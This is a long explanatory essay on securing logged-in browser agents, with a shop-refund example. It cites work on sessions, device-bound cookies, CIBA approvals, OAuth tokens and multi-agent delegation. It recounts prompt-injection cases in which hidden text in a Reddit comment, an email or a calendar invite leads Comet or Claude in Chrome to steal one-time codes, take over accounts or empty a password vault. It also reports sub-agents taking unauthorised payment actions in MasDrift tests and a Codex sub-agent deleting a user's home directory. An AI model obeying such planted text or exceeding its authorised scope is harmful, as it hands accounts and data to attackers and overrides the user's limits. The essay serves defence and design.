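Chrome limits its agent to sites relevant to the task, but Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome determines which sites are relevant, or whether a malicious page could influence the result. Anthropic blocks Claude from some sensitive sites, including banks. This protects a bank account well if the agent can't reach the money from anywhere else.

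### A mailbox that opens other accounts

Many websites accept control of a mailbox as proof of identity. When someone forgets a password, the site emails a link or a code, and anyone who can read the email can get into the account. A signed-in mailbox therefore works as an unofficial identity provider, even for accounts that don't use single sign-on.

*Agentic Browser Security* (Chaikin and Sahib, August 2025) describes an attack of this kind on Comet. Chaikin and Sahib work for Brave, which makes a competing browser. In their demonstration, the user's only action was to click a button asking Comet to summarise a Reddit page that had instructions hidden in a comment. The agent looked up the user's email address in her Perplexity account and requested a one-time password for that account. It found the password in her Gmail, where she was already signed in, and posted the address and password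 in a Reddit reply. The attacker could then take over the Perplexity account.

Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. The flaw appeared to be fixed by 13 August, so Brave published its account a week later. It then added that further tests showed Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

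A year later, the security company Zenity showed the Black Hat audience that an attacker could use an agent with access to a user's mailbox to take over her other accounts. According to Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities*, the attack on Claude in Chrome needed only one malicious email and an everyday request to summarise the inbox. It copied the user's Gmail, shared her entire Google Drive and took over her Slack, X and Claude accounts. Zenity says it worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. According to SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking*, the attacker took over accounts by starting a login or a password reset, and the agent watched Gmail for the code and passed it on. SC Media reports that this got the agent into accounts with multi-factor login. A site that logged the login method would have recorded a correct one-time code, even though no person had read it.

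An attacker can reach many accounts even more directly through a password manager. In another demonstration, a calendar invitation led Comet, Perplexity's browser, to a user's unlocked 1Password extension, and the attacker took the whole vault. 1Password said the root cause was how Comet runs its agent, and Perplexity fixed that problem before Zenity first published it.

The vendors disagreed about how much of this needed fixing. Google patched every flaw Zenity reported to it and paid a $1,000 bounty, according to SC Media, while the other companies said they couldn't reproduce some flaws, had seen them before or didn't think them worth fixing. Anthropic classed the reports it received as "informative", and SecurityWeek wrote in August that the Claude and Atlas findings remained unpatched. OpenAI disputes this for Atlas. A spokesperson quoted in The Indian Express' *Could hackers use AI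 agents to spam your WhatsApp contacts?* (2026) said an update earlier in the year had addressed the issue, and that the same protections cover the browser in the new ChatGPT app. After another of the reports, Perplexity blocked its agent from opening local files, but Zenity says it bypassed the block twice.

Some vendors replied that the agents were working as intended, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. Zenity sells protection for AI agents, and its demonstrations show that these attacks can succeed but don't measure how often they would. The vendors are right that people want an agent that can read an email and then act on another site. But Google fixed the flaws it was shown without removing that ability, so the vendors' reply doesn't settle whether a given flaw should stay open.

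Websites can reduce the damage without waiting for the agents' makers. If Slack and X had required a passkey for both login and account recovery, the attacker would still have had the mail but could not have taken over the accounts just by reading it.

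## Background, scheduled and remote work

A passkey stops an agent that is working without its user present, but websites require one only at certain moments, such as a login or a payment. Between those moments, the session stays open on the assumption that the person who logged in is still using it. That assumption is weakest when the agent works while its user is away, or runs on a computer in a data centre.

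### How a website guesses that the user has left

A website can't detect whether Ines is at her desk, so it relies on two time limits. An inactivity timeout ends the session after a set period without activity, and an overall timeout ends it a set period after the last login, even if the session is still active. *Session Management*, part of the digital identity guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that sites should make people log in again to confirm that they are still present and haven't, for example, walked away without logging out.

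NIST defines the inactivity timeout by the absence of activity "from the subscriber", the account holder, but requires "session activity" to reset the timer. The two were nearly the same when people did all the clicking. But a server can measure only the activity in the session, which includes an agent's requests.

The limits depend on how strong the login has to be. At the lowest level, AAL1, a password is enough. AAL2 requires two factors, such as Ines's password and code, and AAL3 requires a cryptographic key that can't leave its hardware. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* gives the maximum for each level. Most are recommendations, but the twelve-hour maximum at AAL3 is mandatory. The current version, SP 800-63B-4, dates from July 2025 and replaced a draft, NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2024). NIST writes for US government services, so the shop can choose other limits.

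Suppose Ines logs in at 09:00 and goes home at 17:00, just after her last click. She leaves her laptop running, and her agent checks the support queue every ten minutes for urgent tickets. Her session ends at the earlier of two times:

```text
end = min(login + overall limit, last activity + inactivity limit)
```

| Level | Overall limit | Inactivity limit | Session ends without the agent | Session ends with the agent |
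|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL1 | 30 days | None required | 09:00, 30 days later | 09:00, 30 days later |
| AAL2 | 24 hours | 1 hour | 18:00 | 09:00 the next day |
| AAL3 | 12 hours | 15 minutes | 17:15 | 21:00 |

At AAL2, the agent keeps the session open for sixteen hours after Ines leaves, instead of one hour, because each of its 95 checks between 17:10 and 08:50 restarts the one-hour timer. If she logs in again at 09:00 every weekday, the agent has access almost without a break for 120 hours, from Monday morning until 09:00 on Saturday, although she is at her desk for only 40 of them.

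NIST also lets a site warn users before a session ends and offer to keep it active. An agent can accept that offer too. After an inactivity timeout at AAL2, a site may let the user back in with only a password or a fingerprint, as long as the browser still has the session secret. If the browser fills in a saved password, the agent may only have to press "Log in".

The shop can choose not to reset the idle timer for some requests. Developers already have a reason to do this, because a page that automatically checks for new tickets would otherwise keep a session alive all night. But an agent that opens each ticket produces ordinary page views, and if the shop ignored those, it would log Ines out while she was working.

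NIST says a site must not treat an access token as a sign that the user is present unless it has other evidence, because the token may stay valid long after the user has left. NIST's rules for cookies contain no such warning, but the same caution applies to a cookie in a browser with an agent.

The overall timeout is stricter than the inactivity timeout because activity can't extend it, but single sign-on can weaken it. When the support application's session expires at 09:00, the identity provider may still have an open session for Ines and log her in again automatically, as it did for payroll. NIST makes the application responsible for deciding whether her login is recent enough.

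### When the user isn't there to respond

Suppose Ines also gives the agent an evening job. At 20:30 it goes through the day's returns, refunds each customer and closes the ticket. Her session is still open because the agent has kept it active by checking the queue.

The refund tool has the `consequentialHint` label, so the browser asks for confirmation before the first refund, but nobody is in the office to answer. If the agent waits, no refund goes out until morning. By then a colleague may have handled the return by hand, so the agent has to check again before it acts on Ines's approval. If the agent goes ahead after a few minutes without an answer, the prompt provides no protection. Ines could approve the evening's refunds before she leaves, but she would be approving calls that don't exist yet. WorkOS's *How to add human approval to async AI agent actions* (2026) argues that waiting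 for a click in the same browser session works for simple chatbots but fails for agents that run in the background or on a schedule. WorkOS sells login software, but its objection applies to any confirmation that only the absent user can answer.

The session may also expire partway through the job. With the AAL3 limits, Ines's session ends at 21:00 even if the agent is still active. The agent might issue its twenty-fourth refund at 20:59 and then reach a login page when it tries to close the ticket. The customer has been refunded, but the ticket is still open. When Ines logs in the next morning and the agent resumes, it may refund the same customer again. The shop can prevent this by recording which return each refund is for and rejecting any second refund for the same return. Longer sessions would reduce these interruptions but give a thief or a misled agent more time to do harm.

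Ines's role can change before the agent finishes. If she moves to the marketing team that afternoon, a server that looks up her current role for every request will reject the evening's refunds. Some applications instead copy the role into the session at login, so the agent keeps her old permissions until the session ends.

A change of instructions is harder to catch because the server never had the instructions. At 19:00 Ines's manager emails the team that the supplier is recalling the lamps and that customers should get a different model instead of a refund. Ines is on a train and hasn't seen the email. At 20:30 the agent, with a valid cookie and a full queue, starts issuing refunds the shop no longer wants.

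An agent may be able to resume a task without still having permission to continue it. Agent developers put a lot of work into saving the conversation, the remaining steps and the open connections, so that a crash or a closed laptop doesn't lose an hour's work. The saved state records where the agent stopped, but not whether anyone still wants the work done. This mattered less when people did the clicking themselves, because they stopped if they changed their minds.

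One remedy is to keep a record of the task outside the agent's saved state. It would list who approved the task, which actions are covered, when the approval ends and any later withdrawal of approval. The agent's software would check the record before starting, after every interruption and before any action that is hard to undo. If the software couldn't reach the record, the agent might keep reading tickets but would not issue refunds.

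This will sometimes stop an agent that still had permission, but people will notice and can fix it. An agent that carries on after someone has withdrawn the task leaves a log full of successful requests, which nobody has a reason to check.

The record works only if people keep it up to date. The manager's email wouldn't stop the refunds unless she or someone else also changed the record. If Ines's agent vendor keeps the record, the shop's server can't enforce it, because the refund request still arrives with only Ines's cookie.

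If Ines does hear about the recall, she can stop the agent by logging out of the support application. NIST requires her browser to erase or invalidate the session secret when she logs out. But she and the agent share one session, so she can't stop the agent and keep working, or log out for the night and leave the agent running. Logging out of the identity provider alone won't stop the refunds, because the support session continues separately.

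### Moving the login to a cloud browser

A cloud browser can process refunds while the user's laptop is closed, but it needs either a copy of the user's session cookies or its own login.

Thieves also copy cookies, using malware that takes existing session cookies from a browser, or waits for the user to log in to new accounts, and sends the cookies to an attacker's server (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, 2026). Attackers then bundle the stolen logins and sell them (Help Net Security, *To counter cookie theft, Chrome ships device-bound session credentials*, 2026). A thief working from a rented server would send the shop much the same request as Ines's cloud agent, since both would send a valid cookie from an unfamiliar machine in a data centre.

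A site that looks for theft may therefore stop the agent as well. NIST's examples of what might lead to extra checks include a login from an unexpected location or from a cloud service's block of addresses. NIST also lets sites monitor a session for signs of fraud and end it or require a new login. A company that allows payroll access only from laptops it manages would block the cloud browser altogether.

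The shop could relax these checks to let agents in, but thieves can rent space in the same data centres. If it keeps the checks and emails Ines "Was this you?" every evening, she will soon answer yes without thinking.

Device-bound session credentials (DBSC) make copied cookies much less useful. Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, explains how they work in Chrome:

1. When Ines logs in, Chrome creates a pair of cryptographic keys for the session. It stores the private key in secure hardware when the computer has it, such as the Trusted Platform Module in many Windows machines.
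2. The site gives Chrome a cookie that lasts only a short time.
3. When the cookie expires, Chrome proves to the site that it has the private key, and the site issues a new cookie.

According to Help Net Security, nobody can export the keys from the machine. Suppose each cookie lasts ten minutes and someone copies Ines's cookie into a cloud browser at 17:00. The copy works until 17:10 at the latest, and the cloud browser can't renew it because the private key is still in her laptop.

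DBSC was publicly available in Chrome on Windows by April 2026, and Ackerman and colleagues expected a macOS version to follow. On 28 May, Google turned it on by default for customers of Workspace, its office suite, according to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Other websites have to add support to their own login systems.

DBSC doesn't stop an agent in Ines's own browser, because Chrome renews the cookie with the key in her laptop whether she or the agent caused the next request. Rubery writes in *Device Bound Session Credentials now available on Windows* that a site can verify "that a user is on the same device throughout their session". The key proves only that the device is the same, so the site still has to assume that the user is there.

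When Google first announced the technology in 2024, its *Fighting cookie theft using device bound sessions* similarly acknowledged that browsers can't protect cookies from malware with the same level of access as the browser itself.

Device binding may even give a local agent more time. NIST allows longer timeouts for device-bound sessions, though it still requires sites to enforce a limit. If a company lengthens its timeouts because it is less worried about stolen cookies, an agent on the user's laptop will also be able to work unattended for longer.

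If Ines signs in to the cloud browser herself, nobody has to copy a cookie, and the agent gets a separate session with its own timeouts. She can then log out on her laptop while the agent keeps working, but she might forget that the agent is still logged in. The table assumes that the support application doesn't use DBSC.

| What Ines does | Agent on her laptop | Cloud agent with her copied cookie | Cloud agent where she signed in separately |
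|---|---|---|---|
| Closes the laptop | Pauses | Continues | Continues |
| Logs out of the support application on her laptop | Loses access | Loses access if the server ends the session | Continues |
| Logs out of the identity provider only | Continues until the support session ends | Continues until the support session ends | Continues until the support session ends |

Some sites show users a list of their active sessions, and there Ines could end the cloud session without affecting her own.

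### WebMCP without an open page

The WebMCP group decided at a 2025 meeting to start with attended use. The W3C minutes of that meeting also show that the group had merged a document on WebMCP for service workers into its repository. A service worker is a script that the browser runs for a website separately from its pages, for example to handle push notifications. A browser may start one with no page attached, which suits services that outlive a page, according to W3C's *Service Workers Nightly*. If the shop put its refund tool in a service worker, an agent might be able to call it using Ines's session even when she had no support tab open.

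Kostiainen, the group's chair, considered the document in scope only if it met the charter's human-in-the-loop condition. A tool with no open page has difficulty meeting that condition because the user has nothing to watch. The browser could show a notification or open the page when a call needs approval, but the user may not be there to respond.

The group seemed to agree that service workers could also keep tools available between pages, since many websites load a new page at each step. They are poorly suited to running a long job by themselves, because the browser can stop one at nearly any time. A service worker could issue one refund, for example, but something else would have to work through the evening's queue.

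Companies that run browsers in the cloud add to the pressure. Cloudflare's Browser Run service lets developers control remote browsers from their own programs. It gained WebMCP support on 15 April 2026 (Cloudflare, *Browser Run adds WebMCP support*, 2026), almost two months before Chrome's origin trial. Developers have since discussed in the WebMCP repository whether this kind of remote automation, which is behind much of the excitement about WebMCP, belongs in a design that began with attended use. They also raised the case of a user who is present but directs the browser from another program, which the 2025 resolution doesn't clearly cover.

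In an example from Cloudflare, a user asks an agent to find a hotel in Paris with breakfast, and the agent searches and filters the results with the site's tools in a remote browser. When the user asks it to book the first hotel, the agent calls `complete_booking`, which waits until someone opens the remote browser and selects "Confirm Reservation". The user can therefore control the booking without sitting in front of the browser, but only if she knows that her confirmation is needed.

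In May, Google (2026) ruled out headless use because JavaScript handles the tool calls, so a tab or a similar view has to be open. That reason was weak, since a headless browser also loads pages and runs their JavaScript. By 7 August, Google (2026) had softened its wording. Under either version, it remains unclear whether anyone is watching the browser. Ines's laptop has a visible browser window at 20:30, but she is on a train, and a developer can watch a headless browser through a live feed.

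Google's *When to use WebMCP and MCP* recommends MCP servers for background tasks and WebMCP for actions in the page. By that advice, an employee who wants a shop's refunds processed overnight should use a server connection with its own credentials. But a shop that has only a website can't offer that connection, so the employee will probably use the browser.

### Asking for approval on another device

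Ines has her phone on the train, so the approval request could go to it. OpenID Connect has an extension for this, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA). *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a program can contact the identity provider without going through the user's browser, while the user approves on a separate device. Its examples include a call centre checking a caller's identity and a customer using a smartphone to authorise a payment at a till.

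Suppose the agent is about to refund £480 at 20:34. The program that wants approval, which the standard calls the client, sends the identity provider a request like this, along with proof of its own identity (the line breaks are only for reading):

```http
POST /bc-authorize HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

scope=openid%20refunds
&login_hint=ines%40shop.example
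&binding_message=Refund%20480%20A-20533
&requested_expiry=3600
```

The identity provider replies at once with a reference and the number of seconds before the request expires. It then contacts Ines's phone, where she authenticates and approves or refuses. The client can ask for the result at intervals or wait for the identity provider to contact it. If Ines approves, the client receives an ID token and an access token. If she refuses or doesn't answer in time, the client gets no tokens and should cancel the refund. The standard's example request expires after 120 seconds, which suits a customer at a till. This client asks for an hour, but the identity provider decides how long to allow.

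Auth0's *Asynchronous authorization* applies CIBA to agents that work in the background. In one example, an agent finds a flight and a hotel for a business trip, then needs the user's approval to buy them. Auth0 sells this as a product, but the design does restore a person's decision at the time of the action, which the evening job had lost. The user also gives that approval on a device that neither the web page nor the browser agent controls.

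Some of CIBA's safeguards rely on the user being near both devices. The `binding_message` should appear on both screens, so the user can check that the request on her phone matches the one at the till. When Ines is on the train, she can't see the other screen. The message can still describe the refund, but the standard recommends keeping it short and using plain characters, which leaves little room to mention the ten lamps and the reason for returning them.

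The standard also has an optional `user_code`, a secret that the user gives the client before it can send a request to her phone. This prevents strangers from sending her repeated requests in the hope that she approves one by mistake. The client must ask for the code each time and not store it, so an agent working alone can't use it. Fernandez and colleagues say that identity providers should typically exempt clients from this requirement if they already have a secure connection with the user, which could include her agent. But if a customer's message misleads an exempt agent, the agent can send her as many requests as the identity provider allows.

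The choice of client matters more than either safeguard. If the agent's software is the client, Ines's approval gives it an access token, but the shop's refund form still accepts her cookie, so a misled agent could skip the approval and submit the form. The token might also permit more than this one refund, and the identity provider may issue a refresh token too, which the section on credentials covers.

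The shop gets better protection if its own server is the client. When a refund request above £200 arrives in Ines's session, the server can save it, ask for her approval through CIBA, and pay the customer only after she agrees. The server writes the message on her phone from the saved request, so the agent can't misdescribe the amount. The shop doesn't need to know whether an agent sent the request, because it asks for approval either way. Ines still has to know whether the refund is right, and if she hasn't read her manager's email about the recall, she will probably approve it.

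## Sub-agents and multi-agent workflows

Ines's agent can divide the work of processing the evening's refunds by starting one agent to look up orders, another to issue refunds and a third to write to customers. Each is a sub-agent, meaning an agent that another agent starts or instructs to do part of a task. Splitting the work lets several agents run at once, and each has less text to keep track of. If they all work in Ines's browser, they all use her session cookie.

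### Less authority at each step

Suppose Ines asks for a refund on one broken lamp, order A-20417, which cost £48. Her agent starts a sub-agent to look up the price, and the sub-agent only needs to read that order. The authority at each step is a set of permitted actions:

```text
S0  Ines         everything her account permits
S1  first agent  read order A-20417 and its ticket; refund it, up to £48
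S2  sub-agent    read order A-20417

S2 ⊆ S1 ⊆ S0
```

The symbol ⊆ means that every action in the first set is also in the second. Sound delegation keeps the sets nested this way, so each agent passes on no more authority than it received. It also requires a record of who delegated to whom, and a way for Ines to withdraw the sub-agent's authority without stopping the first agent.

*CAPMAS* (2026), a design for passing privileges between agents, adds that an action should use only the privileges that everyone in the chain holds. This matters when a sub-agent has access of its own, for example to the shop's bank account. Ines shouldn't be able to use that access through the sub-agent, the way Hardy's customer used the compiler's.

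With a shared session cookie, the server accepts the same actions from all three:

```text
S2 = S1 = S0
```

The formula still holds when the sets are equal, because nobody has passed on more than they received. The problem starts at the first step, when Ines asked for a £48 refund and her agent got access to her whole account. The agent may tell the sub-agent only to read one order, but that instruction exists only in the prompt, so the server will still accept a refund request from the sub-agent.

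Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, simulated an attacker taking over a sub-agent in a system with 8,100 possible actions. Across 2,000 random scenarios, the attacker could perform all 8,100 when the agents shared one broad credential, but an average of only 1.5 when each sub-agent had a token limited to its part of the task. The researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product for this problem, and the result largely follows from the set-up, because the shared credential permitted every action. Still, it illustrates that an attacker's reach with a shared credential grows with every system a company adds, while with limited tokens it depends only on the task.

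Common software for building multi-agent systems doesn't, by default, narrow authority when one agent passes work to another. Dantuluri and Sundi tested LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that all three leave these limits to the developer. MCP's authorisation rules tie each token to one server but don't narrow the token's authority when work is passed on.

### How an invoice summary becomes a payment

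*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how a request to read can turn into a payment. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox, and one message contains hostile text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a sub-agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user only wanted a summary. The sub-agent calls the payment tool, and the payment service accepts the call because the credential is valid. In a logged-in browser, that credential would be the user's session cookie.

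The example is an illustration, not a reported incident. A check could have stood at every step:

| What happens | Where a check could stand | How the check could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for a summary of her invoices | The agent's software records "read invoices only" before the agent opens any message | The software may misread a vague request |
| The agent reads the hostile message | The software labels the message as outside text | The label may disappear when the agent summarises the message |
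| The agent plans a payment | A second model compares the plan with the user's request | The second model may miss the difference |
| The agent passes the payment to the finance sub-agent | The software refuses to give this sub-agent payment access | The software may not have kept the original limit |
| The sub-agent calls the payment tool | Code around the tool checks the payee and amount | The payment may look like one the user requested |
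| The payment service receives a valid credential | The service asks the user to approve the payment | The user may approve it without reading |

The earlier checks can take into account what the user asked for, but a sub-agent may bypass them. In a browser, it could skip the payment tool and fill in the payment page itself. The payment service can check every request it receives, but it can usually identify only whose credential was used.

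Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend checks in both the software supervising the agents and the service that receives their requests. They work through a similar case in which a calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. Only the supervising software could trace the request to the invitation, but a request that bypassed that software could be reliably refused only by the service. Neither check has to recognise the invitation as an attack, because the user asked for a summary of her meetings and looking up her salary is outside that task.

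The payment service also has no record of the chain of agents. In another of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and a sub-agent charges $847 to her card. To check that charge properly, the payment service would need the identities of the user, the company operating the agents, the first agent and the sub-agent, as well as the user's $1,500 limit. A session cookie identifies the user's session and has no field for the other information. If two copies of the same sub-agent are working at once, even the vendor can't tell which one made the charge unless it gives each copy its own identifier.

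### Limits that disappear between agents

Limits can also disappear without an attack. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens using 600 office tasks. In each, the user requests some work but reserves certain actions for her approval. For example, she may ask the agents to check and prepare a batch of supplier payments, but not to issue any until she approves. The agents have access to the tool that issues payments anyway, along with the tools they need.

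Five models attempted the tasks. Sometimes one agent did everything, sometimes several agents worked as equals, and sometimes supervisors divided the work among sub-agents.

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% | 85% |
| Several agents working as equals | 0.7% | 86% |
| One level of supervisors | 2.7% | 94% |
| Two levels of supervisors | 11.7% | 98% |
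| Three levels of supervisors | 19.8% | 99% |

Supervisors helped the agents finish more tasks but also led to more unauthorised actions. Without a supervisor, an agent that received the user's request could act on it directly, whereas under a supervisor, the agents with the tools worked from the supervisor's version. When limits in the user's request were lost, more than seven in ten were lost at the first handoff, even with three levels of agents. The extra levels mainly gave more agents the chance to act after a limit was lost.

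A month earlier, in July 2026, a coding agent had caused real damage in a similar way. According to Xu and colleagues, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project directory, and a sub-agent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with access to the whole file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

Putting a stronger model in charge may not reduce unauthorised actions. When GPT-5.4 Nano filled every role, agents working under supervisors took an unauthorised action in about 9% of runs. The rate rose to 24.9% when the stronger but more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol supervised Nano agents. When Sol filled every role, the rate was only 1.0%, although the user's limit disappeared in 44.7% of multi-agent runs. Companies commonly combine stronger and cheaper models to save money, but one that tested these two separately would have underestimated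 the risk of combining them.

Xu and colleagues also tested two defences. In the first, each agent narrowed the permissions before passing them on, as in the nested sets. This prevented every unauthorised action, but the agents removed too much because they couldn't predict what the next agent would need. Up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks needed were blocked, and task completion fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. In the second, a separate program worked out the limits from the user's original request and checked every call against them. This reduced unauthorised actions without eliminating them, and changed task completion by at most 4.5 percentage points.

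For Ines's lamp, the second defence would hold every agent to S1. The sub-agent that should only read the order could still refund it, but only that order and only up to £48. This is looser than the nested sets require, but far safer than giving the sub-agent access to her whole account. Narrowing looks easy in Dantuluri and Sundi's simulation because the sub-agents received exactly the permissions they needed, whereas Xu and colleagues' agents had to guess which ones they needed.

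*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) reports a smaller drop in task success for a scheme that passes narrowed permissions and budgets along the chain of agents. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, data theft fell from 75–100% to zero, while task success fell by 8.6 points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Because these tests concentrate on attacks, they don't establish how well agents divide up permissions in ordinary work.

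The *MasDrift* agents used simulated office tools instead of websites, so the rates may differ in a browser. In the main runs with a defence, the researchers automatically approved every confirmation request, which a careful user would not do.

### Several agents in one account

Agents that each stay within their own limits can together exceed a shared one. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, give the example of a customer whose credits from several service agents are each within the agent's limit but together exceed the company's cap.

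Suppose Ines's shop limits goodwill payments to £50 per customer. At 20:31 two sub-agents look up the same customer, both find that she has received nothing, and each pays her £30, so she receives £60. The server can prevent this by checking the customer's total and recording the new payment in a single step, so that the total already includes the first £30 when it checks the second payment.

Two employees with separate logins could make the same mistake. Sharing a session creates another problem, because some applications store the user's current selection in the session. If the support application does this with the open ticket, two sub-agents can interfere with each other:

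| Time | What happens | Ticket selected in the session |
|---|---|---|
| 20:31:00 | The first sub-agent opens the lamp ticket | Lamp |
| 20:31:02 | The second sub-agent opens a kettle ticket to read it | Kettle |
| 20:31:03 | The first sub-agent presses "Refund" | Kettle |

The customer with the kettle gets a refund that no one requested. A person with two tabs open could make the same mistake, but rarely within three seconds. The shop's `request_refund` tool avoids the problem because every call includes the order number.

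Agents can also share data within a page. In *Question about WebMCP logic*, a discussion among Chromium developers, one developer describes a blackjack game in which a human player, an AI player and an AI dealer use the same page. The WebMCP tools all read a single record of the game, and the rules of blackjack determine whose turn it is. Sub-agents working on a customer support page don't take turns, so if two of them edit the same reply, the second may overwrite the first one's work.

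### Stopping a sub-agent

If one sub-agent starts refunding the wrong orders, Ines may want to stop it and let the others finish. The shop can't stop just that one, because all the sub-agents share her session. Valence Security, a company that sells protection for business software, raises the same problem for security teams that want to revoke an agent's access under WebMCP. The agent's vendor may be able to stop one sub-agent in its own software, but then the shop depends on the vendor.

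Timing permission checks is also harder with several agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, write that a change in permissions during a long task must interrupt the agents already at work, so checking permissions only at the start isn't enough.

Suppose Ines finally reads her manager's email about the lamps at 20:40 and tells her agent to stop the refunds. The agent has already given three sub-agents ten returns each, and they will carry on through their lists unless it passes the new instruction to all three. Even then, a sub-agent that is halfway through a refund may not read it in time. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action, which the task record described earlier would allow.

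The flight to Tokyo raises the same difficulty. If the user cancels the trip after the sub-agent has found a flight but before it pays, the sub-agent's authority to charge her card should end immediately. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to do this in the research they reviewed.

Sub-agents may also keep running unnoticed after someone shuts down their supervisor, as Reid and colleagues describe. Closing the browser would stop any sub-agents that depend on it, but not one that the supervisor had moved to a cloud browser with its own login.

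One recommendation is that a supervisor tell its sub-agents to stop when it shuts down. A supervisor that crashes may never send that message, so each sub-agent also needs its own time limit. The platform can cap the number of sub-agents and how often they call other services, which limits the damage from any that keep running. Session expiry is a poor substitute for these controls, because a sub-agent may need five minutes to look up some orders while the user's session may stay open until the next morning.

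### When sub-agents are parts of one program

An agent's maker might reply that sub-agents in one browser are parts of one program. If Ines wants to compare three kettles, her agent might start three sub-agents to read three pages. One company operates them all, they share one task, and Ines is present to stop them, so separate credentials would add very little. WebMCP fits this arrangement fairly well, since Google says a page's tools are available only while the user is on that page.

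The reply also makes sense in terms of responsibility. If the agent buys the wrong kettle, it matters little to Ines which part of the software pressed the button.

A user's limits on a task can be lost when one agent delegates to another, because the second agent receives a paraphrase instead of the exact values that parts of an ordinary program pass to each other. In the *MasDrift* tests, agents lost the user's limits even with only one task and no attacker. A vendor could fix this by checking each call against the user's original request, without changing the session cookie, but the website can't tell whether the vendor has done so.

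The comparison with a single program is even less accurate in three other cases. If Ines asks for refunds and a holiday request at the same time, the sub-agent handling refunds can also open payroll. If she goes home, nobody is there to stop the sub-agents. If she uses one company's browser agent alongside another company's extension, neither company's software can limit or stop the other's agent.

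### When the second agent belongs to another organisation

An agent run by another organisation usually works on that organisation's computers, outside Ines's browser. Suppose the shop's courier has an agent that investigates damaged parcels and needs the customer's photographs of the lamp. Ines's agent could download the photographs and send them to the courier, or it could send her session cookie so that the courier's agent could fetch them itself.

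Sending the courier the cookie would let it read every customer record Ines can read and issue refunds in her name until the session ended. Anyone who broke into the courier's systems could do the same. If the shop used device-bound sessions, the copied cookie would stop working within minutes, but that might still be long enough to copy the records.

Sending only the photographs is much safer, though Ines's agent must still choose the right ones. Reid and colleagues point out that once an organisation has sent data to another, it can't take the data back by itself. It has to rely on the other side's cooperation, a contract or the courts. The courier's reply also brings outside text into Ines's session, and that text may contain hidden instructions.

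Even an honest reply from the courier can mislead Ines's agent. Reid and colleagues warn that a field labelled "authorised" may mean different things in different organisations. The courier might use it for a claim it has agreed to investigate, while Ines's agent takes it as permission to issue the refund.

Surapani and colleagues found no documented system in which two organisations' agents work together without a shared identity provider, policies or logs, so they constructed an example and assessed it. It met none of their seven requirements, which include narrowing authority at each step and being able to withdraw it. Each organisation could verify only the agent it dealt with directly, and when one withdrew authority, this had no effect on the other.

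A company can become part of a multi-agent workflow without planning to. Reid and colleagues note that an assistant built to talk to human customers may end up dealing with a customer's browser agent. If a customer asks Comet to get a refund for a broken lamp, and Comet contacts the shop's chat assistant, agents from two companies are handling the refund, although the shop may believe that only its own is involved.

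## Credentials that name the agent and limit the task

If a customer's agent presented its own credential to a shop, the shop would know that an agent was making the request, whose account it wanted to use and what it had permission to do. Companies already issue such credentials to ordinary programs. For example, an accounting package that collects a shop's invoices every night uses an access token with a stated scope and expiry instead of the bookkeeper's cookie. Most proposals for agents start from this kind of token.

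### From consent to a refund

Suppose the shop adds an interface for programs at `api.support.example`, and the company that makes Ines's agent registers it with the shop's identity provider as Returns Helper. OAuth calls a registered program a client. The client gets its first token in four steps:

1. It sends Ines's browser to the identity provider with a list of the permissions it wants, called scopes.
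2. Ines logs in if she has to, sees that Returns Helper wants to read orders and issue refunds, and approves.
3. The identity provider sends the browser back to Returns Helper with a short-lived code.
4. Returns Helper exchanges the code for an access token and sometimes a refresh token.

The reply in the last step might look like this:

```json
{
  "access_token": "eyJhbGciOiJSUzI1NiJ9...",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
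  "expires_in": 600,
  "refresh_token": "8xLOxBtZp8",
  "scope": "orders.read refunds.create"
}
```

When the agent requests a refund, it puts the access token in a header called `Authorization`. Browsers add cookies to requests automatically, but they don't add this header, so a form that a hostile page submits to the shop won't include the token. A misled agent can still attach the token to a request that Ines never wanted.

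This access token works for ten minutes. The refresh token lets the client get new access tokens without asking Ines again, and it may last for weeks. An agent that processes returns every evening needs something like a refresh token. The ten-minute expiry therefore limits how long a thief could use a copied access token, but not how long the agent can keep working.

Ines can revoke the agent's refresh token and stay logged in herself, which was impossible when she and the agent shared a session. The agent may still be able to act for a few minutes, because many servers check only an access token's signature and expiry, and don't check with the identity provider whether she has revoked access.

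Every copy of the program shares the name Returns Helper. When Auth0 introduced separate identities for agents in July 2026, its *Changelog* (2026) warned that existing agents probably share a client's or a user's identity, so a company can't tell which agent acted.

### Putting the user and the agent in one token

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, argues that agents should stop impersonating users and instead prove what the user has delegated to them, while remaining identifiable as separate parties. Alex Nahas similarly proposed tokens that record both the user and the agent.

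OAuth has had a way to do this for years. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define token exchange, in which a program gives the identity provider one token and asks for another. At 20:30 Ines's agent might send these values:

```text
subject_token   Ines's token
actor_token     the agent's own token
audience        https://api.support.example
scope           orders.read refunds.create
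```

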